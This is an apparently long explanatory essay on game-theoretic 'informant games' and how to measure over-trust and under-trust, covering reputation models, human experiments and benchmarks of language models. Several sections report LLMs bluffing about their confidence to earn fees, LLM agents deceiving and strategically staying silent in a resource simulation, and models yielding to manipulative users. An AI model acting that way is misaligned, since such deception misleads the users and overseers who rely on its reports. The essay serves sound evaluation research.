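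One lie is decisive only because honest informants in this example never make mistakes. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which advisers see noisy evidence, so a false report may be an honest error. Suppose honest informants are right 90% of the time and saboteurs lie half the time. An informant's reputation of 0.8 then falls to 0.44 after one false report and recovers to 0.59 after the next true one. A saboteur can therefore use up some of its reputation on a lie and then start rebuilding it.

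### When an honest adviser lies to protect its reputation

The models of Sobel and of Bénabou and Laroque assume that good advisers tell the truth. Morris lets good advisers choose whether to tell the truth, and finds that concern for reputation can make them lie.

His example is a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist but has concluded that the policy is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may recommend affirmative action to avoid this, even if she cares about her reputation only because she expects to have useful advice to give later and wants the policy maker to listen.

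In the model, an adviser sees imperfect evidence about which of two states holds and sends the decision maker one of two messages. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants the same action. The decision maker learns the true state after acting, and the two then play once more with a new state.

In a simple example, an informant is equally likely to be honest or an innkeeper, and the informant's evidence about the good site is right 80% of the time. The receivers expect honest informants to report their evidence and innkeepers always to say "north". A report of "north" that proves correct lowers the informant's reputation from 0.5 to 0.44, because an innkeeper was certain to say it and an honest informant was not. If the report proves wrong, the reputation falls to 0.17. A report of "south" raises the reputation to 1, right or wrong, because an innkeeper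 would never make it.

This can make an honest informant lose its influence. If staying home yields 2.4, the trust threshold is 0.6. At a reputation of 0.5, a report of "north" is true exactly 60% of the time, so it is just worth following. At 0.44, it is true 59% of the time, and the group stays home. If an honest informant correctly recommends north in round one, its reputation falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and the group won't follow the same recommendation in round two. The informant would keep its influence by saying "south" in round one against its own evidence, and it does better by lying if the second round matters enough.

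Once receivers expect honest informants to say "south" for the sake of appearances, a report of "south" is weaker evidence about the site. Morris proves that if the good adviser cares enough about reputation, no informative equilibrium exists in the first round. Good advisers say the respectable thing more often, which makes the other message more damaging to an adviser's reputation, until bad advisers stop sending it too. The decision maker then learns nothing about the state or the adviser's type.

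Concern for reputation also has two benefits in this model. It makes bad advisers slant their advice less, which Morris calls the discipline effect, and what advisers say helps the decision maker tell good advisers from bad, which Morris calls the sorting effect. Any of the three effects, these two or the loss from good advisers' lies, can be the largest. The two-round game above had only the benefits, because it assumed that honest informants tell the truth.

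If a designer gives a person or a language model the same payoff as the group and calls it the honest informant, the designer should check whether it tells the truth in every round. Otherwise, a receiver who rightly doubts its respectable-sounding advice may look too distrustful. Programming the informant to tell the truth avoids this problem, but the test then cannot show how suspicion affects the advice of an informant who shares the group's payoff.

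### When receivers never see the outcome

Receivers can judge an informant by its record only if they find out which of its reports were true. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study receivers who hear an unlimited stream of messages about one fixed state and act at the end, with no feedback before then. The sender receives a stream of private signals, each correct with the same known probability, and sends a message after each. Rational receivers work out the truth if every possible sender wants them to, but if the sender may be either good or bad, they may never learn it, even with this much evidence.

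Suppose each signal is 75% accurate and a saboteur reverses every signal it gets. After thousands of messages, the receivers find that 75% of them were "north". Either the informant is honest and north is good, or the informant is a saboteur and south is good. Both cases produce the same record, so the receivers cannot tell them apart by collecting more messages. Cheng and Hsiaw use the term *doublespeak* for false messages whose long-run pattern matches what another type of sender would produce in a different state.

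If the receivers began with even odds on the two sites and gave the informant a 60% chance of being honest, they end up 60% sure of north, and further messages cannot make them surer.

An innkeeper can instead use what Cheng and Hsiaw call mimicking. It ignores its evidence and says "north" at random 75% of the time, as an honest informant would if north were good. With the same 60% chance of honesty, receivers who hear this pattern become 71% sure of north. That equals 1/(2 − *p*), the figure for a single "north" from an informant who knows the site and may be an innkeeper. In an earlier version of *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) point out more generally that a long stream of messages leads to the same outcomes as one message from a sender who knows the state.

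Doublespeak can also split a group permanently. Suppose two receivers agree that the informant is 60% likely to be truthful and 40% likely to be a saboteur that reverses its signals. Before hearing anything, one thinks the good site is 70% likely to be north, and the other thinks it is 20% likely. After the same endless stream of mostly "north" messages, the first is 78% sure of north and the second is 73% sure of south. If they have to choose a site, they choose different ones, although both reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs.

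In Cheng and Hsiaw's 2022 version, if the sender is likely enough to be bad, receivers can do worse on average than if they had ignored every message. This can happen because receivers start with different beliefs, and some think too well of the sender. In the 2023 version, a policy maker who expects such harm may limit how many messages the sender can send.

In their model, doublespeak persists even when receivers can pay to check the facts, because too few do so to change how senders behave. If senders also care about seeming good, truthful reporting becomes possible for more kinds of sender and reversal for fewer. Some kinds, however, can still only babble, much as in Morris's model. A test that withholds outcomes therefore measures something different from one that reveals them. Without outcomes, even a very long, consistent series of reports may justify little more trust in the informant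 than the prior did.

### When honesty and ability are both in doubt

An informant's false report may come from dishonesty or from a lack of skill. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who is unsure of both an AI agent's honesty and its skill. The user has a series of tasks, and can do each one herself or pay the agent to attempt it, with the fee being less of a burden to her than the effort. The agent knows whether its chance of success on a task is high or low, and reports one or the other. More able agents have a high chance more often. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic agent tries to maximise its fees, which it earns whether or not it succeeds.

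If the user doesn't hire the agent, she never sees whether it would have succeeded. A strategic agent that expects to fail might therefore want her to turn it down, to keep the failure off its record.

Arghal and colleagues prove that the two-period game has no equilibrium in which strategic agents report honestly. If they did, a report of high confidence would always be true, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence without risking its reputation for honesty, so the threat of losing that reputation would not deter it from lying.

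The agent's reputation determines how much it exaggerates. If the user trusts it enough to keep hiring it after a failure, it claims high confidence on every hard task. If its reputation is weaker, one failure can end its employment, so it weighs the present fee against the risk of losing the next one. An agent that fails 80% of hard tasks bluffs on all of them if the present fee is worth more to it than 0.8 of the next fee. If the present fee is worth half as much as the next, the agent bluffs some of the time, and the user forgives a failure with probability 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375.

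As in the two-round game, the user's beliefs determine how often a dishonest agent bluffs, and the value the agent places on later rounds relative to the current one determines how often the user gives it another chance. If the agent is more patient, the user forgives it more often, but it bluffs at the same rate. In some equilibria agents also hide high confidence, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.

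Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so it could not exaggerate by mistake. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on under 2% of those it would probably complete. It still deceived less than its incentives favored, bluffing 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicted it would always bluff. This seems to be because it put the chance that the user would accept a report of high confidence at 68% on average, when she was certain to accept.

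When the model had to judge its own ability on real mathematics questions, the game's incentives increased its overconfidence, measured as average stated confidence minus accuracy, from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also distinguished less well between its right and wrong answers.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who believed every report the model made in the first test would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover only 29% of this loss, because the rest came from information missing from the reports. Low earnings with a dishonest informant are therefore a poor measure of over-trust, since even a user who corrected perfectly for the dishonesty might have recovered little.

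The same rule about who observes the outcome also affects under-trust. In the two-round game, the group learned whether the report was true even if it stayed at home. If only travellers find out which site was good, a group that starts with too little trust in an honest informant stays at home, sees nothing that could change its mind, and stays at home again. A designer can make under-trust last by hiding the outcome from groups that refuse the advice, or give them a chance to correct it by announcing the outcome every round.

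### Twenty rounds with one that matters most

Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people anticipate that an informant will exploit the trust they have earned. Each receiver played twenty periods with one sender. In each period, the sender saw which of two equally likely states held and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1. The closer the number was to the true state, the more the receiver earned. Under the payment rule, receivers did best within a period by choosing the number that matched their belief, so the choice directly measured trust. The receiver then learned whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

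One-fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's number was from the truth. In the main version, the experimenters made the human senders lie in about half of the twenty periods but let them choose when. Receivers knew the share of machines and the overall rate of lying, but not what the human senders wanted.

About 27% of the human senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth, whereas about 14% would have done so in equilibrium. Over the first five periods, these senders earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. In equilibrium, the two plans would have earned the same, just as lying early and waiting earned the same in the two-round game.

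The tactic worked because receivers did not become wary in the fifth period. In equilibrium, a receiver who has heard only true messages gives the fourth a 92% chance of being true and the fifth only about 65%. The actual receivers trusted the fifth message about as much as the fourth, with an average belief of about 71% that it was true. Out of 100 senders, 20 were machines and about 22 were people using the tactic, so after four true messages the fifth was true a little less than half the time, well below what receivers believed. Among receivers who had heard four true messages, 57% never became less trusting through the fifth period. Only 24% first became less trusting in the fifth.

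Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by the way receivers interpreted the record. A receiver who knows that people lie half the time overall may assume that they are equally likely to lie in every period. The chance that a human sender tells the truth four times running is then 1/16, and the belief that the sender is a machine should be

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8

Such a receiver gives the fifth message a 90% chance of being true, because even a human sender might tell the truth. But a sender who can gain by lying in period five has good reason to tell the truth until then. If all human senders told the truth in the first four periods, four true messages would be no evidence about the sender's type, and the right belief would still be 0.2. If they all then lied, the fifth message would be true only 20% of the time.

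The arithmetic in both cases is correct, but the receiver who reaches 0.8 wrongly assumes that a dishonest sender behaves the same way regardless of what it stands to gain. She counts each true message as evidence of honesty, although a saboteur would have sent it too.

In Ettinger and Jehiel's account, a quarter of the players reason fully and three-quarters reason coarsely. Coarse receivers make the assumption just described, and coarse senders lie or tell the truth at random because they overlook how each message affects later trust. Fully rational senders always tell the truth until the fifth period and then lie. A few coarse senders do the same by chance, so the predicted rate of this tactic is 27%. A rational receiver who knows this mix of senders should give the fifth message an even chance of being true.

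Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of one-quarter to fit the senders, so the match with 27% is weak evidence for the theory. The same share also roughly fits the receivers and several other versions of the experiment, which is better evidence. The tactic was about as common when only 10% of senders were machines, when the fifth period counted ten times as much, and when human senders could lie as often as they liked. In equilibrium, the first two changes should have altered its frequency. Telling receivers what the senders wanted made little difference in the first two plays, but the receivers improved with more experience. From the third play, the tactic no longer earned significantly more than lying earlier.

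In the 2016 paper, the rate of patient deception fell to 5% when the game ended straight after the fifth period. This does not fit the equilibrium, in which later periods should make no difference and a quarter of senders being rational would have produced a much higher rate. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that senders may be less inclined to expect naive receivers when the important period is also the last. A designer should not treat 27% as the usual rate of patient deception, because the length of the game can change it a great deal. If a human saboteur never waits to deceive, the experiment cannot test whether receivers would be fooled.

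### When people refuse advice they should take

*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) reports an experiment in which the opposite mistake appeared. An adviser and a guesser played for ten or twenty rounds with a virtual pot that was either red or blue. Three-fifths of the balls in the pot matched its colour, and the pot stayed the same throughout. In each round the adviser drew three balls, putting each back, and sent a hint of "red" or "blue" to the guesser, who then guessed the pot's colour. The guesser learned only at the end whether her guesses had been right.

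In the main versions, the adviser was unbiased with probability 0.5 or 0.8. An unbiased adviser earned points when the guesser was right. A biased adviser earned points whenever the guesser chose a particular colour, which was equally likely to be red or blue.

In theory, the guesser should always follow the hint if she has no evidence of her own. A biased adviser's favourite colour is right half the time by chance, and an unbiased adviser does better. For example, an unbiased adviser who sees three draws is right 65% of the time. If half the advisers are unbiased, the first hint is right about 57% of the time. Even if 10% are unbiased, it is right slightly more than half the time. The guesser has no safe option, so rejecting the hint means betting on the other colour. Kamijo and colleagues prove that if advisers behave as the theory predicts, following the hint remains the best choice in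 every round, whatever the share of unbiased advisers.

Guessers followed the adviser's hints only about 75% of the time. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because both colours were gambles for the same prize and each correct guess added equally to the chance of winning it. Guessers were less likely to follow a hint that differed from the previous one, and they also became less likely to follow as the adviser repeated the same colour for more rounds.

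Guessers had good reason to be suspicious of repetition, because a biased adviser keeps naming its favourite colour. When they knew that every adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less willing to follow the hint, though revision still did. But suspicion of bias alone does not justify betting on the other colour. A biased adviser's hint carries no information, so a guesser who is nearly certain of bias should regard the colours as about equally likely and still lean slightly towards the hint.

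In theory, changing a hint is a sign of good faith, since a biased adviser never switches from its favourite colour. Guessers seemed to understand this, since the more often the adviser had changed its hint, the more likely they thought it was unbiased. But they followed changed hints less, perhaps because a change suggests that the evidence is nearly balanced.

They may also have been right to do so, because human advisers did not use their evidence as the theory assumes. An unbiased adviser should add up all the balls it has seen, but 89.5% of the hints from unbiased human advisers matched the majority of the latest three balls. Suppose such an adviser says "blue" three times and then "red". Each hint is equally good evidence, so the pot is about 77% likely to be blue, and the guesser should reject the latest hint. Kamijo and colleagues argue convincingly that this habit does not justify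 the penalty for repetition, because repeated hints from such an adviser are good evidence for the colour. However, it could justify part of the penalty for revision, so good judgement may explain some of the missing 25%.

Guessers followed advice more often when the adviser was a computer program. The estimated increase was 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5, so it could be due to chance. Among biased advisers the increase was clearer, at 15 points with a standard error of 6.7. Kamijo and colleagues attribute this to guessers not suspecting the program of hidden motives. But guessers were also told exactly what rule the program followed, including its 10% error rate, and were told nothing similar about the human advisers. The possibly biased programs also played for twenty rounds, while the possibly biased humans played for ten. The experiment therefore cannot show whether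 people trust an adviser more because it is a machine or because they know its rule.

In another version, the guesser drew one ball of her own in each round. The share of correct guesses did not fall, although her evidence could in theory damage communication by giving her a reason to reject advice, and advisers might respond to that. Guessers also followed fewer wrong hints. Without their own evidence, they had rejected a quarter of the advice but had trouble identifying which advice to reject.

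### When people over-trust and when they under-trust

Receivers in the Ettinger and Jehiel experiment were sometimes too trusting and sometimes too cautious, so the two experiments do not show that people are generally gullible or generally suspicious. Receivers who had heard only true messages trusted too much in the fifth period, when caution would have helped them most. In other periods, they were usually more cautious than the evidence justified. Even after fifteen or more true messages, when the sender was almost certainly a machine, they allowed on average at least a 6% chance that the next message was false.

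A plausible explanation is that people pay more attention to how the record looks than to what each type of informant would have done in the same position. They over-trust when a saboteur has good reason to build a clean record and then suddenly has reason to spoil it. They under-trust when advice looks suspicious but is still better than the alternative, as with the repeated hints in the experiment by Kamijo and colleagues. Slow learning may also contribute, since the receivers who saw long clean records moved in the right direction but not far enough.

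Other differences between the experiments could also account for the contrast. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers saw after every period whether the message was true, while Kamijo and colleagues' guessers saw nothing until the end. The receivers could also express mild doubt by adjusting a number, but the guessers could express it only by betting against the adviser, so some of their refusals may have been expressions of mild doubt. Ettinger and Jehiel also told their receivers that people lied half the time overall, which may have encouraged them to assume the lies were spread evenly.

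Both experiments paired one informant with one receiver. In a group, an informant's clean record also gives each receiver a reason to expect the others to follow, so it may increase over-trust just when a saboteur is ready to exploit it. A false report can have the opposite effect, like the rumour in the one-round game.

An informant game can test whether receivers consider the informant's incentives or only count its true reports. Different groups see the same four true reports, and only the stake in the fifth round changes. If that stake is no higher than before, a saboteur had little reason to wait until then to lie, so the record is good evidence of honesty, but it is much weaker evidence if the stake is five times as high. Receivers who consider incentives should follow the informant less often when the stake is higher, while those who only count true reports will follow equally often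 at both stakes.

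## Measuring over-trust

Whether a group trusts its informant too much depends on how likely the informant is to be honest, so how often the group follows reports can't measure over-trust by itself. A group that follows every report does well if 80% of informants are honest and badly if only 40% are. Counting successful deceptions doesn't measure it either, because that leaves out the losses from distrusting honest informants.

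Every test needs matched rounds in which the payoffs, the wording and the length of the informant's record stay the same, but the informant is honest in one round and a saboteur in the other. The receivers also need some clue to which one they face, such as a free conversation or an earlier claim they can check. If a stranger only says "north", the receivers can't tell an honest informant from a saboteur. A group that still follows honest informants more often over many rounds has probably found a clue the designer left by accident, perhaps in the prompt. Without clues, the designer can still vary the prior probability that the informant is honest and see whether the group follows more readily at 0.7 than at 0.3.

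If saboteurs sometimes tell the truth, the designer should count their true and false reports separately, because following a saboteur's true report helps the group as much as following an honest informant's.

### Two groups and two pools of informants

Suppose each group acts as a single player and saboteurs always lie. As before, a group gets 4 for following true advice, 0 for following false advice and 2 for staying at home. Group A follows 90% of true advice and 80% of false advice, while Group B follows 60% of true advice and 20% of false advice.

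Group A earns an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 with an honest informant and 0.4 with a saboteur. Group B earns 3.2 with an honest informant and 1.6 with a saboteur. If 80% of informants are honest, A earns 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 3.12 and B earns 2.88. If only 40% are honest, A earns 1.76 and B earns 2.24. The two groups earn the same if 2/3 of informants are honest.

The reports each group follows and refuses also reveal mistakes. Over 100 rounds at a prior of 0.4, only 36 of the 84 reports A follows are true. That is 43%, below the trust threshold of 0.5, so A must be following some reports it should refuse. Two-thirds of the reports B follows are true. At a prior of 0.8, two-thirds of the reports each group refuses are true, so both groups are too cautious in some rounds.

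### Telling true advice from false

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Applied to an informant game, the theory assumes that each report leaves the group with some degree of conviction that it is true. Conviction has a bell-curve distribution, with the same spread for true and false reports but a higher average for true ones. The group follows a report when its conviction is above a cut-off.

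*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. *Bias*, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative *c* means the group follows readily, and a positive *c* means it is reluctant. If *H* is the share of true reports the group follows and *F* the share of false ones,

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

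*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows true advice | 90% | 60% |
| Follows false advice | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Bias (*c*) | −1.06 | 0.29 |
| Average earnings at a prior of 0.8 | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| Average earnings at a prior of 0.4 | 1.76 | 2.24 |

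B is much better at telling true advice from false. A earns more at a prior of 0.8 only because it follows advice more readily, which works well when most informants are honest.

The best cut-off depends on the prior. At a prior of 0.4, B's cut-off is almost ideal for a group with its sensitivity. At 0.8, B would do best to follow 97% of true advice and 76% of false advice, which is close to A's rates and would earn B 3.24. An observer who saw only the 76% would call B gullible, even though B would be making the best use of its ability to tell true advice from false.

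### Earnings lost and beliefs stated

Researchers who study people advised by AI often count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that this leads to contradictions. A team of a person and an AI may do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person relies on it too little. Yet researchers using the usual count may attribute most of the team's losses to over-reliance, because the person accepted the AI's errors.

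One method compares a decision maker's earnings with those of a rational decision maker who has the same information, and divides the shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following advice too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following the wrong pieces of advice. To separate the two, the method calculates the most anyone could earn while following advice exactly as often as the decision maker did.

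If the clues are enough to identify every saboteur, a perfect reader would earn 2.8 at a prior of 0.4. Group A follows 84 of every 100 reports. At that rate it could earn at most 1.92, by following all 40 true reports and 44 false ones, so its reliance loss is 0.88. It actually earns 1.76, so its discrimination loss is 0.16. Group B follows 36 of every 100 reports and has a reliance loss of only 0.08, but its discrimination loss is 0.48. A mainly needs to follow fewer reports, while B needs to get better at choosing which ones to follow.

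The benchmark must use only the information the receivers had. If the clues reveal less, even a perfect reader earns less, so the designer has to recalculate both losses.

Earnings and error counts can rank players differently. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to rely on, check or help a fallible partner, and calculated the expected cost of every available action. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the best action more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (93.2% against 90.1%), but its mistakes were worse. Its average excess cost was 3.7% of the gap between the best and worst actions, about three times DeepSeek's 1.2%.

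Chu and Huang also built 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how the partner behaved. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its action between histories exactly when it should have, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 86% of the pairs. In one pair, the best choice was an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and a performance contract after the partner failed. Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and a costlier guaranteed contract after failure. It reacted to the evidence correctly but chose too much protection both times. An informant game that checks only whether receivers grow warier after a lie would not detect this mistake.

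The experimenter can also ask receivers how likely a report is to be true and compare their answers with the calculated probability, much as Ettinger and Jehiel did. The timing of the question matters. The comparison helps show whether a mistake lies in the receiver's belief or decision. For example, a receiver who gives a report a 40% chance of being true but follows it when the threshold is 50% has a sensible belief but makes a poor decision. Correct beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. When Chu and Huang told models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, some errors disappeared but new ones appeared.

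A single score for stated beliefs can hide the difference between sensitivity and bias. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and what turned out to be true, has this problem. A designer should therefore report average beliefs separately for true and false advice.

### Testing models with users who may be right

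*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to test whether seven language models could tell correction from manipulation. Each model first answered exam questions repeatedly, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. A simulated user then pressed the model to switch to a wrong answer if it had been right, or to the right answer if it had been wrong. The user applied the same forms of pressure in both cases, by disagreeing, claiming expertise, repeating the demand or citing a textbook.

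Earlier tests had mostly counted how often models abandoned correct answers. A model that never changes its mind does perfectly on such a test, although nobody can correct it. By including cases where the user was right, the researchers could calculate *d′* and *c*. These are four of their results:

| Model and pressure | Gave in to a wrong user | Gave in to a right user | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
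| GPT-6 Luna Pro, claimed expertise | 5% | 56% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, repetition | 21% | 83% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| Ministral 3 14B, plain disagreement | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cited textbook | 97% | 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to a wrong user four times as often under repetition as under claimed expertise. Its sensitivity (*d′*) was the same in both conditions, so repetition made it more willing to concede but no worse at telling correct users from wrong ones. Ministral accepted as many corrections as GPT-6 Luna Pro did under repetition, but it also gave up far more correct answers. DeepSeek's *d′* was negative, but its 95% interval includes zero, so DeepSeek may simply have been unable to tell correct users from wrong ones.

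When the user cited a textbook instead of just disagreeing, five of the seven models became more willing to concede, and four became less sensitive to whether the user was right. One flaw in the design is that the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. This is unlikely to explain the drop in sensitivity, because a model that recognised the real textbooks should have become more sensitive.

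A more serious difficulty is that the questions a model got wrong may have been harder than the ones it got right, and it may have held its wrong answers less firmly. The models could also work through a question again after the user objected, whereas receivers in an informant game can't work out which site is good. Their sensitivity has to come from what they can learn about the informant, so these values of *d′* don't predict how the same models would do in that game.

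The measure also fails when receivers almost always follow the informant or almost always refuse. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, which left too few refusals to estimate its sensitivity. In such cases, the designer should change the payoffs or the prior until the receivers sometimes follow and sometimes refuse.

In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama, never made the change without valid verification, whatever pressure the user applied. Giving way in conversation therefore did not predict making an unauthorized change. A test of over-trust should end with a choice that has consequences, and the designer should record that choice separately from its outcome.

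### Why stated trust can mislead

Asking a model how much it trusts its partner would be simpler. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, compared this approach with two others. They used 24 ways of building trust between two copies of the same model, such as friendly small talk or a system prompt describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust with an 18-item psychological questionnaire, a test of whether one copy could persuade the other to change its answer to a question, and investment games. In these games, a model chose how much money to give a partner, who would receive a multiple of it and could return some.

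Every approach to building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. The other measures did not reliably show this change. After small talk, DeepSeek-V3 became much easier to persuade, but its questionnaire answers barely changed and it invested less when the stakes were high. Across the 24 ways of building trust, the correlations between questionnaire scores and persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13, and those between investment and persuasion were all slightly negative. The two persuasion tests correlated at 0.88 with each other.

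Each correlation is based on only 24 points, so the weak negative ones could be noise. They still give no reason to substitute a questionnaire or a classical trust game for a persuasion test. The persuasion test doesn't measure over-trust either, because it counted any change of answer as a success, even if the new answer was better. It measured readiness to follow but not sensitivity. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.

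In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) found that a model reported increasing trust in partners who were exploiting it. Five agents split a restaurant bill over ten rounds. Each round, every agent announced whether it would order a cheap or an expensive meal, then ordered. If all five ordered expensive meals, each earned 2. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent played with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, its trust in them rose from 2.08 to 3.27 on a five-point scale, while its earnings stayed well below 2. The Claude agents had begun to announce their expensive orders honestly. Llama's ratings followed the accuracy of the announcements, which is a reasonable meaning of trust, but they did not show whether Llama was gaining from the relationship.

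The trust scores that researchers infer from behaviour depend on the method of calculation. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which a running average summarised the signals from repeated negotiations. Changing how quickly old signals lost weight in the average moved the detection rate from 85.0% to 92.2%, although the negotiations were the same. A designer should commit to such settings before seeing the results.

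### Informants that deceive by saying nothing

A designer may measure how often an informant deceives by classifying each of its messages as true or false, but this misses cases where the informant withholds what it knows. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such withholding *strategic silence* in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*.

In their simulation, four agents running GPT-5.4 shared a settlement that needed food and water for ten rounds. Each agent saw only the events in its own region. Every round, it wrote a private plan for the researchers, could send messages, and then moved, gathered supplies, delivered them or stayed where it was. The prompts did not mention deception. The researchers ran 50 games in which all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive, 50 in which each agent's goal was to end with the most resources, and 50 with mixed goals.

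They compared each message with what its sender had seen. A language model then read the private plans and judged whether the agent had intended to deceive in the way it did, including by withholding information. Shi's thesis gives these rates:

| | Shared goal | Mixed goals | Competing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive share of messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
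| Deceptive messages per 100 agent turns | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Turns with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Share of those turns with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

Agents with a shared goal sent deceptive messages almost three times as often per turn as competing agents. But competing agents more often planned deception without sending a deceptive message, in about 23 cases per 100 turns compared with about 3 for agents with a shared goal. When both kinds are counted, the total is higher for competing agents, at about 31 cases per 100 turns compared with about 26.

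The rate for agents with a shared goal may also be too high. The researchers counted a report as fabrication if the sender had not seen the facts itself, even if it was passing on true news from another agent, as agents with a shared goal have good reason to do. The figures for silence depend on whether the private plans reflect what drove the agents' behaviour, and all of them come from one model. They still show that counting false messages can make the wrong group of informants look more deceptive.

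In the five-receiver game, the informant must name a site, so a saboteur can mislead only by what it says. If the designer lets informants stay silent, the log should record what the informant knew in every round, and the benchmark should treat silence as evidence. Suppose honest informants who know the good site speak 90% of the time and saboteurs speak half the time. If the prior probability that the informant is honest is 0.5, one silence lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Receivers who ignore the silence will trust the informant's next report too much.

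### Confounds and their controls

Telling receivers that a traitor may be present can make them suspicious of everyone. They then follow both honest informants and traitors less often, while their sensitivity (*d′*) hardly changes. Basta and colleagues saw this pattern when they added one sentence warning GPT-6 Luna not to simply agree with the user. When users claimed expertise, the rate at which it gave in to them fell from 7% to 4% if they were wrong and from 61% to 49% if they were right, while *d′* stayed at about 1.7. Experimenters can control for this by stating the prior in the same neutral words in every round, whichever type of informant is present, and by running some games without any warning for comparison.

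**Obedience.** A model may go north because somebody told it to, without believing that north is good. Every user in the exam-question test asked the model to change its answer or insisted on a particular one. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user asked it to double-check, but nearly all of them when the user pushed a specific answer. It then always obeyed the system's verification rule. This behavior looks at least as much like following instructions as trusting the user. To tell the two apart, a designer can have the informant report a fact ("the good site is north") instead of giving an order, and can add rounds in which the receivers know that a coin toss chose the message. If staying home earns 3, following such a message earns only 2 on average, so a receiver that follows it anyway is probably obeying.

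The same problem affects informants. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents lied to a simulated customer in about 38% of the relevant rounds when the lies arose from their incentives, and in about 91% when they were told to lie. To study motives, a designer should tell the saboteur what it earns and let it choose whether to lie.

**Models that recognise a test.** A model may have learned about the stag hunt or Werewolf in training and reproduce the behaviour expected in those games. Stage names can also influence its choices. Shi suggests that the labels "plan", "announcement" and "action" may lead agents to think about the gap between what they say and what they do. A large change in choices when only the story changes is a sign of this problem. Experimenters can control for it by running the same payoffs and information under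 several stories, such as choosing a supplier or a software package, and reporting the results for each.

**Identical models in every seat.** Copies of one model may understand each other's messages in ways that other models don't. In the restaurant game, five Llama agents earned 2.99 each on average, but one Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned only 0.02. A test with only Llama agents would have missed this weakness. Designers should rotate different models through the informant and receiver seats and report each combination separately.

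A study can have many choices but too few independent games. Ten games with five receivers and twenty rounds produce 1,000 choices, but the choices within a game share an informant and a history. If any two choices from the same game have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 choices carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. If the result changes when the designer leaves out one or two games, the study may have too few. Basta and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole questions, keeping together all the conversations about each one. The designer should likewise resample whole games, and add new games instead of more rounds.

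**Software errors can look like strategy.** In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected an earlier release of their benchmark. A limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the program silently replaced with fixed actions. They also corrected the equilibrium bluffing rate in one game from 0.34 to 2/3. In an informant game, a program that records empty answers as "stay at home" would make a model that hit the length limit look as if it distrusted the informant. The designer should count invalid answers separately, read a sample of the raw transcripts, and calculate the benchmark from the rules the program actually runs.

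## Testing one language model as informant and as listener

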